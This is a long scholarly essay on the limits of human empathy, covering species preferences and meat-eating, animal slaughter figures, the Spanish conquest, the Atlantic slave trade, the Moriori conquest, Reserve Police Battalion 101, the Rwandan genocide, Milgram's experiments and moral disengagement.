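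Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn the strong adult preference when they find out how their society uses animals, perhaps in adolescence. Research summarized by TABLE, a food systems platform, fits this idea: children are less likely than adults to class farm animals as food and find eating meat less acceptable. But the boat experiments compared different people at different ages and found no change between ages five and nine. Adults may also have thought harder about what a human death means to a family. The results show that the strong preference isn't present from the start, but not whether people absorb it from custom or reason their way to it.

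Adults also don't always favour humans as strongly as they did in the choice involving 100 dogs. Spanish adults were almost evenly split (−0.15) when choosing between one clever person and five ordinary monkeys.

### Eating animals with minds

Most people who eat meat say they dislike harming animals, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) proposed that people ease this conflict by thinking of the animals they eat as having less of a mind. They first asked Australian students to rate 32 animals on capacities such as fear, pain, memory and planning. Meat-eating students attributed less mind to the animals they were more willing to eat (*r* = −0.42). This could simply mean that people avoid eating animals they consider intelligent.

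In a second experiment, 66 meat-eating students saw a picture of a cow or a sheep in a field and read that it would spend most of its time eating grass. After rating its mental capacities from 1 to 7, they did an unrelated task for five minutes. Then they saw the other animal, also in a field, but read that it would go to an abattoir and end up as meat in supermarkets. The average rating fell from 4.30 to 4.08. But the animal bound for slaughter always came second, so the students might have rated any second animal lower.

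The third experiment dealt with this problem:

1. Each of 120 students rated the mind of a cow or a sheep.
2. After another task, they agreed to join a study of food in which they might have to eat meat.
3. They wrote an essay on how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with roast meat and apples on the table in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat afterwards, and others expected an apple.
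4. While the experimenter fetched plates, they rated the animal whose meat was on the table.

Ratings fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students who expected meat but hardly changed among those who expected an apple (4.40 to 4.38). Students whose ratings fell further reported slightly less negative emotion (*r* = −0.19).

Three of the same researchers reported a similar effect in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010). People who had just eaten dried beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals than people who had eaten nuts. According to *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024), later work has found broadly similar effects. The effects are small, though. Students about to eat roast beef still rated a cow's mind near the middle of the scale, so they played down its mind rather than denying it. Bastian and colleagues add that many people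 probably stop feeling any conflict after years of eating meat.

This may help explain why people treat dogs and pigs so differently. The Americans who divided money between charities thought the two animals had similar minds but gave dogs more than twice as much. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found that people favoured dogs over other animals more strongly when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. It suggests that on reflection people give dogs and pigs roughly equal moral status, but they like dogs better. Pigs therefore receive less concern partly because few people have lived with one.

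### How many animals

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) counted more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered for meat in 2022, about 75 billion of them chickens. It records fish only by weight, and for the same year it reported about 94 million tonnes of farmed aquatic animals and 91 million tonnes caught in the wild. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimated the number of individual fish by dividing the tonnage of each species by a typical body weight. Their ranges are wide because typical weights are uncertain. The last column divides each total by a world population of 8 billion.

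| Animals killed in a year | Total | Per human |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals (FAO, 2022) | over 80 billion | over 10 |
| Farmed fish (estimate for 2019) | 78–171 billion | about 10–21 |
| Wild-caught fish (yearly average, 2000–2019) | 1.1–2.2 trillion | about 140–275 |

At 10 land animals a year, an average person who lives to 73 accounts for about 730. Many wild-caught fish are small species that companies grind into feed for other animals.

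FAO's slaughter counts don't show how the animals lived. The Sentience Institute, a research group that favours expanding the moral circle, estimates that about three-quarters of the world's farmed land animals live in intensive systems, where farmers keep large numbers in close confinement. It puts the US share at about 99%, based on the government's farm census. The US figure is more reliable because the worldwide one depends on assumptions about countries with poor records.

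### Laws, votes and vegetarians

People also restrain themselves for animals' sake. Britain passed a law against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822, and every American state now treats some forms of animal cruelty as a felony. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. In 2016, about 78% of Massachusetts voters supported a ban on selling eggs and some meat from tightly confined animals, and about 63% of California voters backed a similar measure in 2018.

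These protections are far from ending intensive farming. Most American states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws, and the Department of Agriculture does not apply the federal law on humane slaughter to chickens. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to abolish intensive livestock farming.

Governments, companies and charities also spent an estimated $124–143 billion on protecting biodiversity in 2019, according to *Financing Nature*, a report by the Paulson Institute and others. That is roughly $16 to $18 per person worldwide. This spending is weak evidence of empathy, because much of it protects forests, water and whole species, and conservationists sometimes kill individual animals to save a species.

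Vegetarian traditions are better evidence that people will give up something they could enjoy. Jains believe it is wrong to harm any living creature, and most eat no meat. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 39% of Indian adults called themselves vegetarian. Some avoid meat because of ritual purity or caste, but for many, sparing animals is part of their religion.

### Missing feeling or cheap food

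People who buy meat from intensive farms might feel nothing for the animals, or they might feel something but care more about price, taste and habit. We can't tell which from their purchases. A commercial hen lays about 300 eggs a year, or 25 dozen, so a dozen eggs takes roughly two weeks of her life. If cage-free eggs cost a dollar more, someone who buys the cheaper ones evidently values sparing a hen two weeks in a cage at less than a dollar, but that value could be zero or 90 cents.

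Votes can show weak concern for animals that purchases do not. Someone who would pay only a cent to spare one hen will not pay an extra dollar for cage-free eggs in a shop. But she may vote for a ban, because the same dollar then comes with better conditions for millions of hens. Someone with no concern for hens would not have this reason to vote for it. Majorities in Massachusetts and California voted for bans when most eggs sold in America came from caged hens, which suggests weak but real concern. However, some voters may not have expected prices to rise.

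Other evidence suggests that people do feel for animals. They play down a cow's mind when they are about to eat beef, which they would have no reason to do if they felt nothing for cows. Caviola and Capraro found that people favoured humans over animals less when they thought emotionally, which would be odd if the preference came only from a lack of feeling. But differences in empathy may matter too. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* cites studies in which vegetarians and members of animal-protection groups had stronger empathic brain responses to animals than other people did. These studies can't show whether the stronger response led people to give up meat or developed afterwards.

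A better test would offer shoppers two products with the same price and taste that differ only in how the animals lived. Shoppers who felt nothing for the animals would choose at random, while those who care but usually put price first would choose the product from better-treated animals. Researchers could also measure people's feelings as they watch slaughterhouse footage, then track their purchases for several months. If distressed viewers kept buying the same meat, a lack of empathy couldn't be the explanation. Recording who declines to watch would also help, since people who feel nothing have little reason to decline.

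Concern probably differs between species. For cows and pigs, the evidence suggests that people feel concern but let other considerations outweigh it, or avoid feeling it. It is much less clear that people feel much concern for fish. Bastian and colleagues expect less inner conflict over eating chickens and fish, because people attribute less mind to them. Chickens and fish are also the animals that people kill in by far the largest numbers.

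### Is it wrong to prefer one's own species?

People favour humans because they are human, but this doesn't show that they are wrong to do so. The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularised the word "speciesism" in the 1970s, argued that this preference is a prejudice like racism. He thought that if a pig and a child suffer equally, their suffering matters equally. Someone who replies that only rational beings have full moral status must explain why that status extends to a newborn baby or a severely disabled adult.

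Defenders of human priority have several replies. Carl Cohen argued that rights belong to the kind of being that can make and answer moral claims, so a human whose disability prevents this still has rights as a member of that kind. Shelly Kagan suggested that it may matter what a being could have been. A man whose brain was damaged at birth could have been a person who reasons and plans, whereas a pig could not. Bernard Williams denied that human priority has to rest on a property of this sort. In his view, humans have no standpoint outside human life from which to rank species, and loyalty to one's fellow humans needs no further justification. Many of the participants who said that every species should put its own first seem to have held a similar view.

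Critics answer that a racist can also appeal to loyalty. Williams thought the cases differed, because racists usually feel they need to invent some further fact about the people they despise, while "he's a human being" already works as a reason for helping someone. People do talk this way, but that doesn't prove they are right.

Even if loyalty to humans is justified, it doesn't justify everything people do to animals. It applies most clearly to the sinking boat, where someone has to drown, but a farmer who cages a hen is seldom choosing between the hen's life and a human's. Adam Smith, too, accepted that people's feelings are partial, but not that they may injure an outsider for gain. In Böhm and colleagues' formula, loyalty can justify giving an animal's losses less weight than a human's. Justifying a cage that saves a few cents an egg requires a further argument that the hen's losses count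 for almost nothing.

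## What did conquerors and slave traders do to people outside their group?

People have also made similar arguments about other people. In 1550 Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, asked a panel of theologians and jurists whether Spain could justly make war on the peoples of the Americas. By then, Spaniards had been waging war there for more than fifty years.

### Forced labour in the Caribbean and Mexico

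In 1492 Columbus reached Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Within about ten years the Spanish Crown was assigning groups of the island's Taíno inhabitants to individual colonists under a system called the *encomienda*. Each colonist was supposed to protect these people and teach them Christianity, and in return he could make them work, often in gold mines. As the workers died, colonists raided the Bahamas for people to replace them.

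On 21 December 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told the colonists of Santo Domingo that they were living in mortal sin. "Are these not men?" he asked about the Indigenous people they forced to work. The colonists demanded a retraction, but he repeated the charge the following Sunday. King Ferdinand was angry with the friars, but in 1512 he issued the Laws of Burgos, which kept forced labour but limited it. The laws required forty days' rest for miners after every five months of work, and forbade colonists to beat workers or call them dogs.

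Bartolomé de las Casas, a colonist who became a priest, was slow to object. In 1513 he saw Spanish soldiers massacre villagers at Caonao in Cuba. He was horrified, but his pity for the victims did not stop him from accepting an encomienda, a grant of Indigenous forced labor, on the island. He gave it up in 1514. By his own account, he changed his mind while preparing a sermon on a Bible passage that condemns offerings taken from the poor.

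Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 regional estimates in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* and concluded that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. The middle half of their results runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million. By 1600 about 6 million were left, a fall of 90%. Estimates for single places are even less certain. Las Casas reported that Hispaniola had 4 million people when Columbus arrived, and modern scholars working from his report have proposed anything from 60,000 to 8 million.

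Koch and colleagues think disease caused most of the deaths. Smallpox killed an estimated 30–50% of Mexico's indigenous people in 1520 alone, and other diseases followed. If eight new diseases arrive in turn and each kills 30% of those still alive, about 6% (0.7⁸) survive them all.

Some historians, including Andrés Reséndez, blame slavery, overwork and hunger for more of the deaths, at least in the Caribbean. The first well-documented smallpox epidemic there began in late 1518, but a census in 1508 had already counted only 60,000 people on Hispaniola. Koch and colleagues date the island's first outbreak of disease to 1497, so illness may have contributed to the earlier losses too. The deaths probably can't be divided correctly between disease and mistreatment, because each made the other worse. For example, a starving miner with nobody to nurse him was more likely to die of measles.

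The Spanish kept demanding labour from people who were visibly dying, which is better evidence of how callous they were than the number of deaths. The death toll is a poor measure because the Spanish did not understand infection and wanted their workers alive.

### The New Laws and the Valladolid debate

Las Casas spent decades lobbying the court, and in 1542 Charles issued the New Laws. The laws forbade colonists to enslave Indians, as the Spanish called them, for any reason. They also stopped colonists from inheriting encomiendas, so the system would have ended as its holders died. Charles had a selfish reason to agree, since he did not want the colonists to become a hereditary nobility beyond his control.

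In Peru, the viceroy tried to enforce the laws, and colonists led by Gonzalo Pizarro rebelled and killed him in 1546. In Mexico, the official responsible for enforcement suspended the most hated clauses before anyone rebelled. Charles gave way on inheritance in 1545 but kept the ban on slavery. Royal courts freed some slaves, but colonists on distant frontiers went on taking captives. Later viceroys drafted Andean villagers to work in the silver mines of Potosí.

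Charles suspended new conquests while his panel met at Valladolid in 1550 and 1551. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle who had never been to the Americas, spoke in favour of war for about three hours. Las Casas replied by reading from a manuscript for five days.

| Sepúlveda's case for war | Las Casas's reply |
|---|---|
| Indians are barbarians whom nature intends to obey wiser people | They have cities, laws and arts, and no whole nation is naturally unfit to govern itself |
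| Idolatry and human sacrifice break natural law and deserve punishment | Christians have no authority to punish unbelievers who were never their subjects |
| War will save the innocent people whom Indians sacrifice | War will kill far more innocent people than it saves |
| Conquest will make it easier to convert them | Force cannot produce faith |

Sepúlveda's third argument appeals to pity for the victims of human sacrifice. Bloom suspects that such pity makes people more willing to attack whoever hurt the victims. Sepúlveda claimed that Mexicans had sacrificed over 20,000 people a year. Las Casas said it was fewer than fifty, which is almost certainly too low, but his reply requires only that the war kill more people than the sacrifices would have.

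The panel left no known verdict, and conquest resumed. In 1573 Philip II told his officials to call it "pacification".

### The Atlantic slave trade

In 1516 Las Casas himself suggested bringing African slaves to the Caribbean to spare the Indians. He extended his concern to Africans only decades later, when he learned that the Portuguese enslaved them just as unjustly and came to regret his suggestion.

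SlaveVoyages (2008), an essay accompanying a database of about 36,000 voyages, estimates that 12.52 million captives left Africa for the Americas and 10.7 million landed. About 1.8 million people, or one in seven, did not land, and most of them died at sea. This count excludes captives who died before boarding a ship.

Many of the people who profited never saw a captive. Merchants in Liverpool or Nantes bought shares in a voyage, and families far from any port bought the sugar. Captives were recorded as quantities. In Spanish America the unit was the *pieza de Indias*, with a healthy adult man counted as one, a woman as 0.8 and a child as half. The database has the captain's name for 31,942 voyages but almost no names of the people he carried, although a separate list covers about 91,000 captives whom naval patrols found on captured ships.

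The law treated captives as property. In 1781 the crew of a British ship, the *Zong*, threw about 130 Africans overboard, saying they were short of water. The owners then claimed £30 for each of them from the insurers. Lord Mansfield, who judged the dispute, remarked that in law it was as if the crew had thrown horses overboard, and nobody was tried for murder.

Slave ship owners usually made more money by keeping captives alive, and many paid captains according to how many captives they sold. Owners protected captives out of financial interest rather than moral restraint, and that protection failed on the *Zong* once the owners could claim insurance for captives who were killed.

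Sailors on slave ships heard and smelled the people below deck, so distance can't explain the sailors' conduct. John Newton, a devout Christian who later wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s. He gave up the sea because of illness, and wrote afterwards that he had had no scruples at the time about whether the trade was lawful. He didn't condemn it publicly until 1788.

African rulers and merchants sold Europeans most of the captives in the Atlantic slave trade, often prisoners from other communities. In 1526 King Afonso of Kongo complained to the king of Portugal that traders were carrying off his subjects, including his own relatives. He had sold foreign prisoners himself, and objected mainly to losing people under his own protection.

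According to SlaveVoyages, Europeans who thought about the slave trade saw no moral difference between shipping Africans and shipping wheat. This is true of many of them, but some objected. The Spanish friar Tomás de Mercado warned merchants around 1570 that they could not take part without sinning, and Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, a century before abolition became a mass campaign.

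### The conquest of the Moriori

The Moriori, the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, were much closer to their Māori conquerors in descent and language. The islands lie 767 km south-east of mainland New Zealand. Davis and Solomon write in the encyclopedia Te Ara that the Moriori probably came from the mainland in about 1500. They share the Polynesian ancestry of Māori, and their language is close to an early southern Māori dialect. A chief named Nunuku had forbidden killing centuries before the conquest, and the Moriori still largely kept his law.

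In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed from Wellington to the Chatham Islands. The Spinoff's *The Moriori myth and why it's still with us* explains that they had lost their own homes in the Musket Wars, a series of conflicts between Māori groups. They intended to take the land and expected little resistance, according to the historical account in the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020). They came in two trips on an overcrowded British ship. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* reports that most of the 470 or so passengers on the first trip were sick when they landed. The Moriori nursed them back to health.

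The newcomers then began walking across the islands to claim the land, as was their custom, and killed Moriori who resisted. About 1,000 Moriori men met to decide whether to fight. The younger men wanted to, and pointed out that they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the elders prevailed. When the men went home, the newcomers attacked. They killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest.

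Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. Some died of European diseases, and others of what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. Only 101 Moriori remained in 1862. The British representative in New Zealand had warned in 1836 that the invasion would probably lead to "extermination or enslavement", but the colonial authorities did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 and left the slaves with their captors. The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* includes an apology for this, and records that a court in 1870 gave more than 97% of the land to Māori.

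Moriori and the Crown agreed on this account, but not all of the conquerors' descendants accepted it. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, which represents the tribe on the islands, questioned its accuracy while the New Zealand Parliament was considering the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*. The committee examining the bill considered the account accurate.

Shared ancestry did not protect the Moriori from the Māori invaders, who treated them as outsiders. The invaders called them *paraiwhara*, or "blackfellas", apparently borrowing a white colonists' insult for Aboriginal Australians. Māori conquerors on the mainland often married into a defeated group to strengthen their claim to its land, but on the Chathams they generally forbade such marriages.

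But the invaders may not have needed any special contempt for the Moriori to kill and enslave them. Māori also killed and enslaved thousands of other Māori in the Musket Wars, and one of the invaders later told the land court that they had acted according to their custom. Norms seem to have mattered. The widespread killing stopped soon after Māori Anglican teachers arrived in 1841, but slavery continued.

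### Inferring feeling from conquest

Conquerors may not be typical of the societies they come from. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spanish soldiers, while Castile, the kingdom most of them came from, had at least four million people. If one Castilian in a thousand had been ruthless enough to join him, there would have been enough for eight such expeditions. The conquest is therefore weak evidence of what an average Castilian would have felt for an Aztec. Most of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital in 1521 were indigenous enemies of the Aztecs, above all Tlaxcalans.

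This explanation works less well for the other two cases. The slave trade relied on many ordinary investors and customers, and the people who sailed to the Chathams were families looking for a new home, not adventurers.

Contempt is also hard to tell from greed, because conquest is often profitable, and indifference to the victims can then lead to the same conduct as hatred. Cruelty that works against the perpetrator's own interests is better evidence of hostility. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims against the Crown, found that the invaders killed Moriori at whim for a time and forbade them to have children, Verdon reports in the *New Zealand Herald*. Both practices left the masters with fewer workers, though the killings may have benefited them by frightening the survivors into obedience.

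Some conquerors later brought the conquered into their own society. Rome gave citizenship to nearly all free people in its empire in 212. In Mexico, Cortés granted Isabel Moctezuma, a daughter of the Aztec emperor, an encomienda, which entitled her to the forced labour of other indigenous people. She also married Spaniards. Such arrangements helped conquerors rule, so they don't prove that conquerors felt empathy, just as conquest doesn't prove that they lacked it. But they do show that people treated as enemies could become allies or relatives within a decade or two.

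Critics such as Montesinos came from the same society as the men they accused, so its culture did not make concern for the victims impossible. But they lacked the power to make others act on that concern. They achieved most when their aims also served the Crown's interests, and least where colonists could ignore the Crown.

These cases are good evidence that ordinary human empathy often fails to restrain the strong when harming the weak is profitable and nobody can stop them. But we can't tell from them how much of the harm came from weak empathy. To find out, historians would need to compare conquests with similar profits and power imbalances but different amounts of empathy for the victims, and they have no such cases.

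The record is also lopsided, because people write down massacres more often than decisions not to commit one. The Moriori council is an exception. The men there had the numbers and strong reason to attack the invaders, but they held back. As far as the accounts show, the elders asked them to keep a law, not to pity the invaders.

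## How do ordinary people come to take part in mass killing?

German policemen from Reserve Police Battalion 101 shot about 1,500 Jews at the Polish village of Józefów on 13 July 1942. Most of them had just passed up a chance to refuse, and they gained very little from the killing, whereas the invaders of the Chatham Islands wanted land and slave traders wanted money. Historians know a lot about the battalion because investigators in Hamburg questioned 210 of its former members in the 1960s and early 1970s.

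### The offer at Józefów

*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) uses these interrogations to reconstruct the massacre. The battalion had about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg, one of the least Nazified cities in Germany. The ordinary policemen were 39 on average, and the army considered them too old for the front. Over 60% came from the working class, and many had been dockers or truck drivers. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. All the men had grown up before the party took power and had known other moral standards.

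Their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, was a 53-year-old career policeman they called "Papa Trapp". He had orders to send the village's young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. At daybreak he explained the orders to his men with tears in his eyes. He said he disliked them but they came from above, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and another ten or twelve men came forward.

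Each policeman in the first squads met his victim face to face and walked into the forest with him or her. The victim lay down, and the policeman fired into the victim's neck at point-blank range. One man deliberately missed his fourth victim, then ran off and vomited. Another asked to stop when he found that his second victim was German, a mother from Kassel with her daughter. Most of the men avoided shooting infants, although they had been ordered to. Some hung around the trucks trying to look busy, and officers excused others who asked to stop or kept missing on purpose. But most kept shooting until they had lost count of the people they had killed. That evening the men drank heavily and hardly spoke.

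Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) studies Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that shot Jews in occupied Poland. It estimates that 10–20% of the men refused to shoot, avoided it or stopped, and that the rest killed, although almost all were horrified at first.

The work soon became easier for the policemen. The battalion mostly cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the extermination camp at Treblinka, and it left much of the worst violence to auxiliaries whom the Germans had recruited in prisoner-of-war camps. The policemen also went on what they called "Jew hunts", searching the forests for escaped Jews and shooting anyone they found. Some of the men who had been sick at Józefów later volunteered for firing squads. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Ordinary Men*, the battalion shot about 38,000 Jews in 16 months. The battalion also sent at least 45,000 to Treblinka.

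Men who kept out of the shooting risked little. A reserve lieutenant who owned a lumber business told Trapp that he would take no part in actions against Jews without an explicit order. Trapp protected him, and the lieutenant was later recalled to Hamburg and then promoted. Browning notes that in over forty years of postwar trials, no defendant documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to severe punishment.

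Browning thinks loyalty to one another influenced the men more than fear of their superiors. The battalion had to carry out the shooting, so anyone who refused left an unpleasant job to his comrades. He also risked their contempt in a hostile country where he had nobody else to turn to. Refusing could look like a reproach to the others, so most of those who stopped said they were "too weak" to kill, not that they were "too good". War and years of racist propaganda made it easier to go along, because the men had come to see Jews as part of the enemy.

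### Goldhagen's reply

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same interrogations for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men had killed because they thought it was right. He and Browning debated this at a symposium in Washington, published as *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate*. They agreed that great numbers of ordinary Germans had taken part, many of them voluntarily.

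Goldhagen claimed that Germans had long regarded Jews as a powerful and evil race that Germany had to get rid of. Among 28 prominent antisemitic writers who proposed solutions to the "Jewish problem" between 1861 and 1895, he counted 19 who called for extermination. He argued that the Nazi state only had to put an existing belief into action. The table shows how the two men interpret the same evidence about the battalion.

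| Evidence | Goldhagen | Browning |
|---|---|---|
| Some men felt sick and asked to stop | They were squeamish about blood but approved of the killing | They were reluctant to kill, and most overcame it |
| Men feared looking like cowards | Nobody feared looking like a friend of the Jews, so they must all have thought the killing just | They were thinking about their own reputations, not about the victims |
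| Trapp mentioned bombs falling on Germany | He was appealing to the men's belief in a Jewish threat | German officers also used the bombing to justify killing Italian civilians |
| Men volunteered for firing squads | They wanted to kill Jews | Some came to enjoy killing, but most did it when assigned |

Much of the disagreement is about which testimony to believe. The policemen spoke to investigators who could charge them, and Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators* reports that fourteen of them went on trial in 1967. Goldhagen therefore disregarded any statement that excused the speaker unless other evidence supported it. Browning objected that this rule removes almost every sign of reluctance, so the remaining testimony is bound to show willing killers. For example, the rule excludes the testimony of the man who vomited in the woods. At his first interview he claimed to remember only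 a few minor deportations, but he returned two days later without a summons and said he wanted to unburden his conscience.

But Browning's reading has a similar weakness. The policemen hardly mentioned antisemitism, though they may still have felt it. German law counted racial hatred among the base motives that make a killing murder, so admitting to it would have been dangerous.

Evidence from people other than the German policemen is more useful. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. He said that three of the thirteen Germans there never joined the expeditions against Jews, and that nobody bothered them about it. At least one of the others killed with enthusiasm, but Rufeisen had the impression that the men saw killing Jews as dirty, unlike fighting partisans. Battalion 101 also included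 fourteen young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism. One German witness said they took part in every action after Józefów. Two of them later wrote about their service and listed everything they had done to resist the Germans, but neither claimed to have refused to shoot Jews. Their silence is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that they did not refuse.

Goldhagen's best evidence comes from a forced march of prisoners from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. An adjutant of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and treat the prisoners well. Over the next three weeks the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, but none of the roughly 600 other women who had set out with them. Pressure to obey can't explain the killings, because the guards were disobeying orders, and pressure from comrades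 doesn't explain why they killed only Jews.

Hatred of Jews clearly influenced whom Germans killed and how cruelly they did it. But the Luxembourgers seem to show that men could become killers without a uniquely German hatred, and many of the policemen were reluctant at first. Browning's combination of prejudice, war and conformity explains more of the evidence than Goldhagen's single cause.

### Neighbours in Rwanda

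In April 1994, someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. His government was fighting a civil war against the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led mostly by members of the Tutsi minority. Over the next hundred days, officials, soldiers and militias led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi, and many civilians from the Hutu majority joined in. At least 500,000 people died.

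Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons who had pleaded guilty and received their sentences. Only one of them had attacked alone, and the average group had 116 people. Straus used their answers to estimate the total number of perpetrators, by which he meant anyone who joined a group that killed or seriously injured civilians:

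1. An attack involved an average of 22 people from each *cellule*, the smallest unit of local government. Groups changed from day to day, so he raised this to 30–35 for the whole genocide.
2. He multiplied that number by the 5,852 cellules where he thought genocide had taken place, which gives about 176,000 to 205,000 people.
3. He added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, then subtracted some people for areas that had few Tutsi or that the rebels captured early.

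His final estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14–17% of adult Hutu men. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* later estimated that courts had convicted about 229,000 to 234,000 people of violent crimes.

Most of these people probably did not kill many victims themselves. The prisoners in Straus's sample admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. As an illustration, 180,000 ordinary participants killing at that rate would account for 126,000 of 500,000 deaths. Another 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots would then have killed the remaining 374,000, or about 19 people each. The prisoners may have understated what they did, but Straus thinks a small minority did most of the killing.

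His book *The Order of Genocide* attributes the violence mainly to the civil war, a powerful state and the social pressure that came with it, and a system that classified everyone by ethnicity. It gives less weight to widespread ethnic hatred and radio propaganda. According to Shaw's 2007 review of the book, most participants took part mainly because they feared what other Hutu would do to them if they refused. Local leaders of the killing were more concerned about the rebels and the president's death.

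Straus warns that the prisoners had most reason to distort what they said about their motives, their crimes and their relations with Tutsi. They had little reason to lie about the size of a group, so his estimate of the number of perpetrators is more reliable than his evidence that they acted out of fear. A killer who blames orders or threats looks less guilty than one who admits to hatred, and many of the former perpetrators Caspar interviewed in Rwanda and Cambodia said they had simply followed orders.

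Omar McDoom's research relies less on what killers say about their motives. He compared participants and non-participants in the violence from one Rwandan community. LSE's *Social networks and close quarters* reports that the killers had much larger social networks. Ties to other participants mattered most, especially family ties. In *Who kills?*, McDoom (2011) mapped the homes of 2,557 residents and found that people were more likely to join in if they lived with or near others who did. Friends and relatives often resemble each other, so the map can't prove that participants recruited one another. But the results don't fit the idea that killers are usually loners or misfits.

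McDoom also found that the violence started early even in some places where local officials opposed it, so some of the pressure must have come from ordinary people. The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii conducted interviews in two rural communities for *Killing Neighbors* (2009). She similarly found that people often joined through relatives, friends or local leaders, and that belonging to a group drew them into violence they might not have committed alone.

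### People who killed some and saved others

Fujii noticed that some of the men who killed in groups helped Tutsi when they were away from the group. The sociologist Aliza Luft found similar stories in killers' testimony. We can't explain such cases by saying that killers have too little empathy and rescuers have a lot, because the same men both killed and helped.

Campbell (2010) uses social distance to explain why the same person kills some people and rescues others: he kills those who are distant from him and rescues those who are close. For example, a Hutu militiaman might hide his Tutsi wife's brother, then go out and kill Tutsis he doesn't know. This is an extreme form of parochial empathy, because the boundary runs between people of the same ethnic group. The policeman who stopped killing when he met a mother from Kassel may be another example, although several of his comrades remembered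 Jews from Hamburg and Bremen among the victims they met.

Many Rwandans killed neighbours they knew well, so closeness can't be the whole explanation. Writing for Good Authority, Luft identifies four influences on whether a killer also saved people, including money. Rich men could sometimes pay to avoid killing, an option that poor men with the same feelings didn't have. Whether people kill or rescue therefore doesn't reliably show how much empathy they feel.

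### Milgram's experiments

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary Americans would go when a scientist told them to hurt someone. He told participants that they were helping to study learning. Each time a man in another room gave a wrong answer, they had to give him a stronger electric shock, up to a switch marked 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was acting, but participants heard him protest, scream and finally fall silent. About two-thirds of them continued to the 450-volt switch.

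Fewer participants continued to the end when the victim was closer. The share fell to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when the participant had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When two other supposed participants refused to go on, only 10% continued to the end. But when someone else pressed the switch and the participant only helped, almost everyone continued.

Milgram believed that people in such situations stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants went on because they identified with the scientist and believed in his research, which they call "engaged followership". The experimenter had four standard phrases for urging people on, and only the last, which told them they had no other choice and must continue, was plainly an order. In Jerry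 Burger's partial repetition of the study in 2009, everyone who heard that phrase refused. In 2014 Haslam, Reicher and colleagues asked people to pick insulting words for increasingly likeable groups, and appeals to the value of the science kept them going longer than orders did.

This account seems to explain Milgram's experiments better than his own does, though insulting words are a mild substitute for electric shocks. Participants may also have doubted that the shocks were real. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues reported that those who believed the man was in pain were more likely to stop.

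Engaged followership describes committed Nazis better than it describes most of the men at Józefów. Trapp told them he disliked the task, and few of them seem to have taken pride in it. If they were following anyone they identified with, it was probably Trapp and the other policemen more than Hitler.

### Quieting the conscience

People who do something they would normally condemn usually need a way to live with it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement and described eight ways people do it. The examples in the table come mainly from the records that Browning and Goldhagen used.

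| Mechanism | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presenting the harm as a duty | Otto Ohlendorf, whose unit killed tens of thousands of Jews, wrote that he had confronted "demons" who were fighting Germany |
| Euphemistic labelling | Giving it a harmless name | German documents called the murder of Jews in the countryside around Mir "clearing the flatlands" |
| Advantageous comparison | Comparing it with something worse | Trapp reminded his men that bombs were killing German women and children |
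| Displacement of responsibility | Blaming an authority | Trapp said that "orders were orders" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Sharing the blame with a group | Men who had surrounded a ghetto said they were "only in the police cordon" |
| Disregard of consequences | Ignoring or playing down the results | Policemen put people on trains to Treblinka and did not see them die |
| Dehumanization | Seeing the victim as less than human | One killer said that he and his comrades had not recognized Jews as human beings |
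| Attribution of blame | Saying that the victims deserved it | Rwandan extremists blamed Tutsi for the president's death, although nobody knew who had killed him |

We can't tell from these examples when the men had the thought. A policeman who told an investigator in 1964 that he had only stood in the cordon may have thought so at the time or come up with it later as a defence. Trapp's remark about the bombs is better evidence because he made it before the shooting, apparently to make the shooting easier.

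### Do killers see their victims as human?

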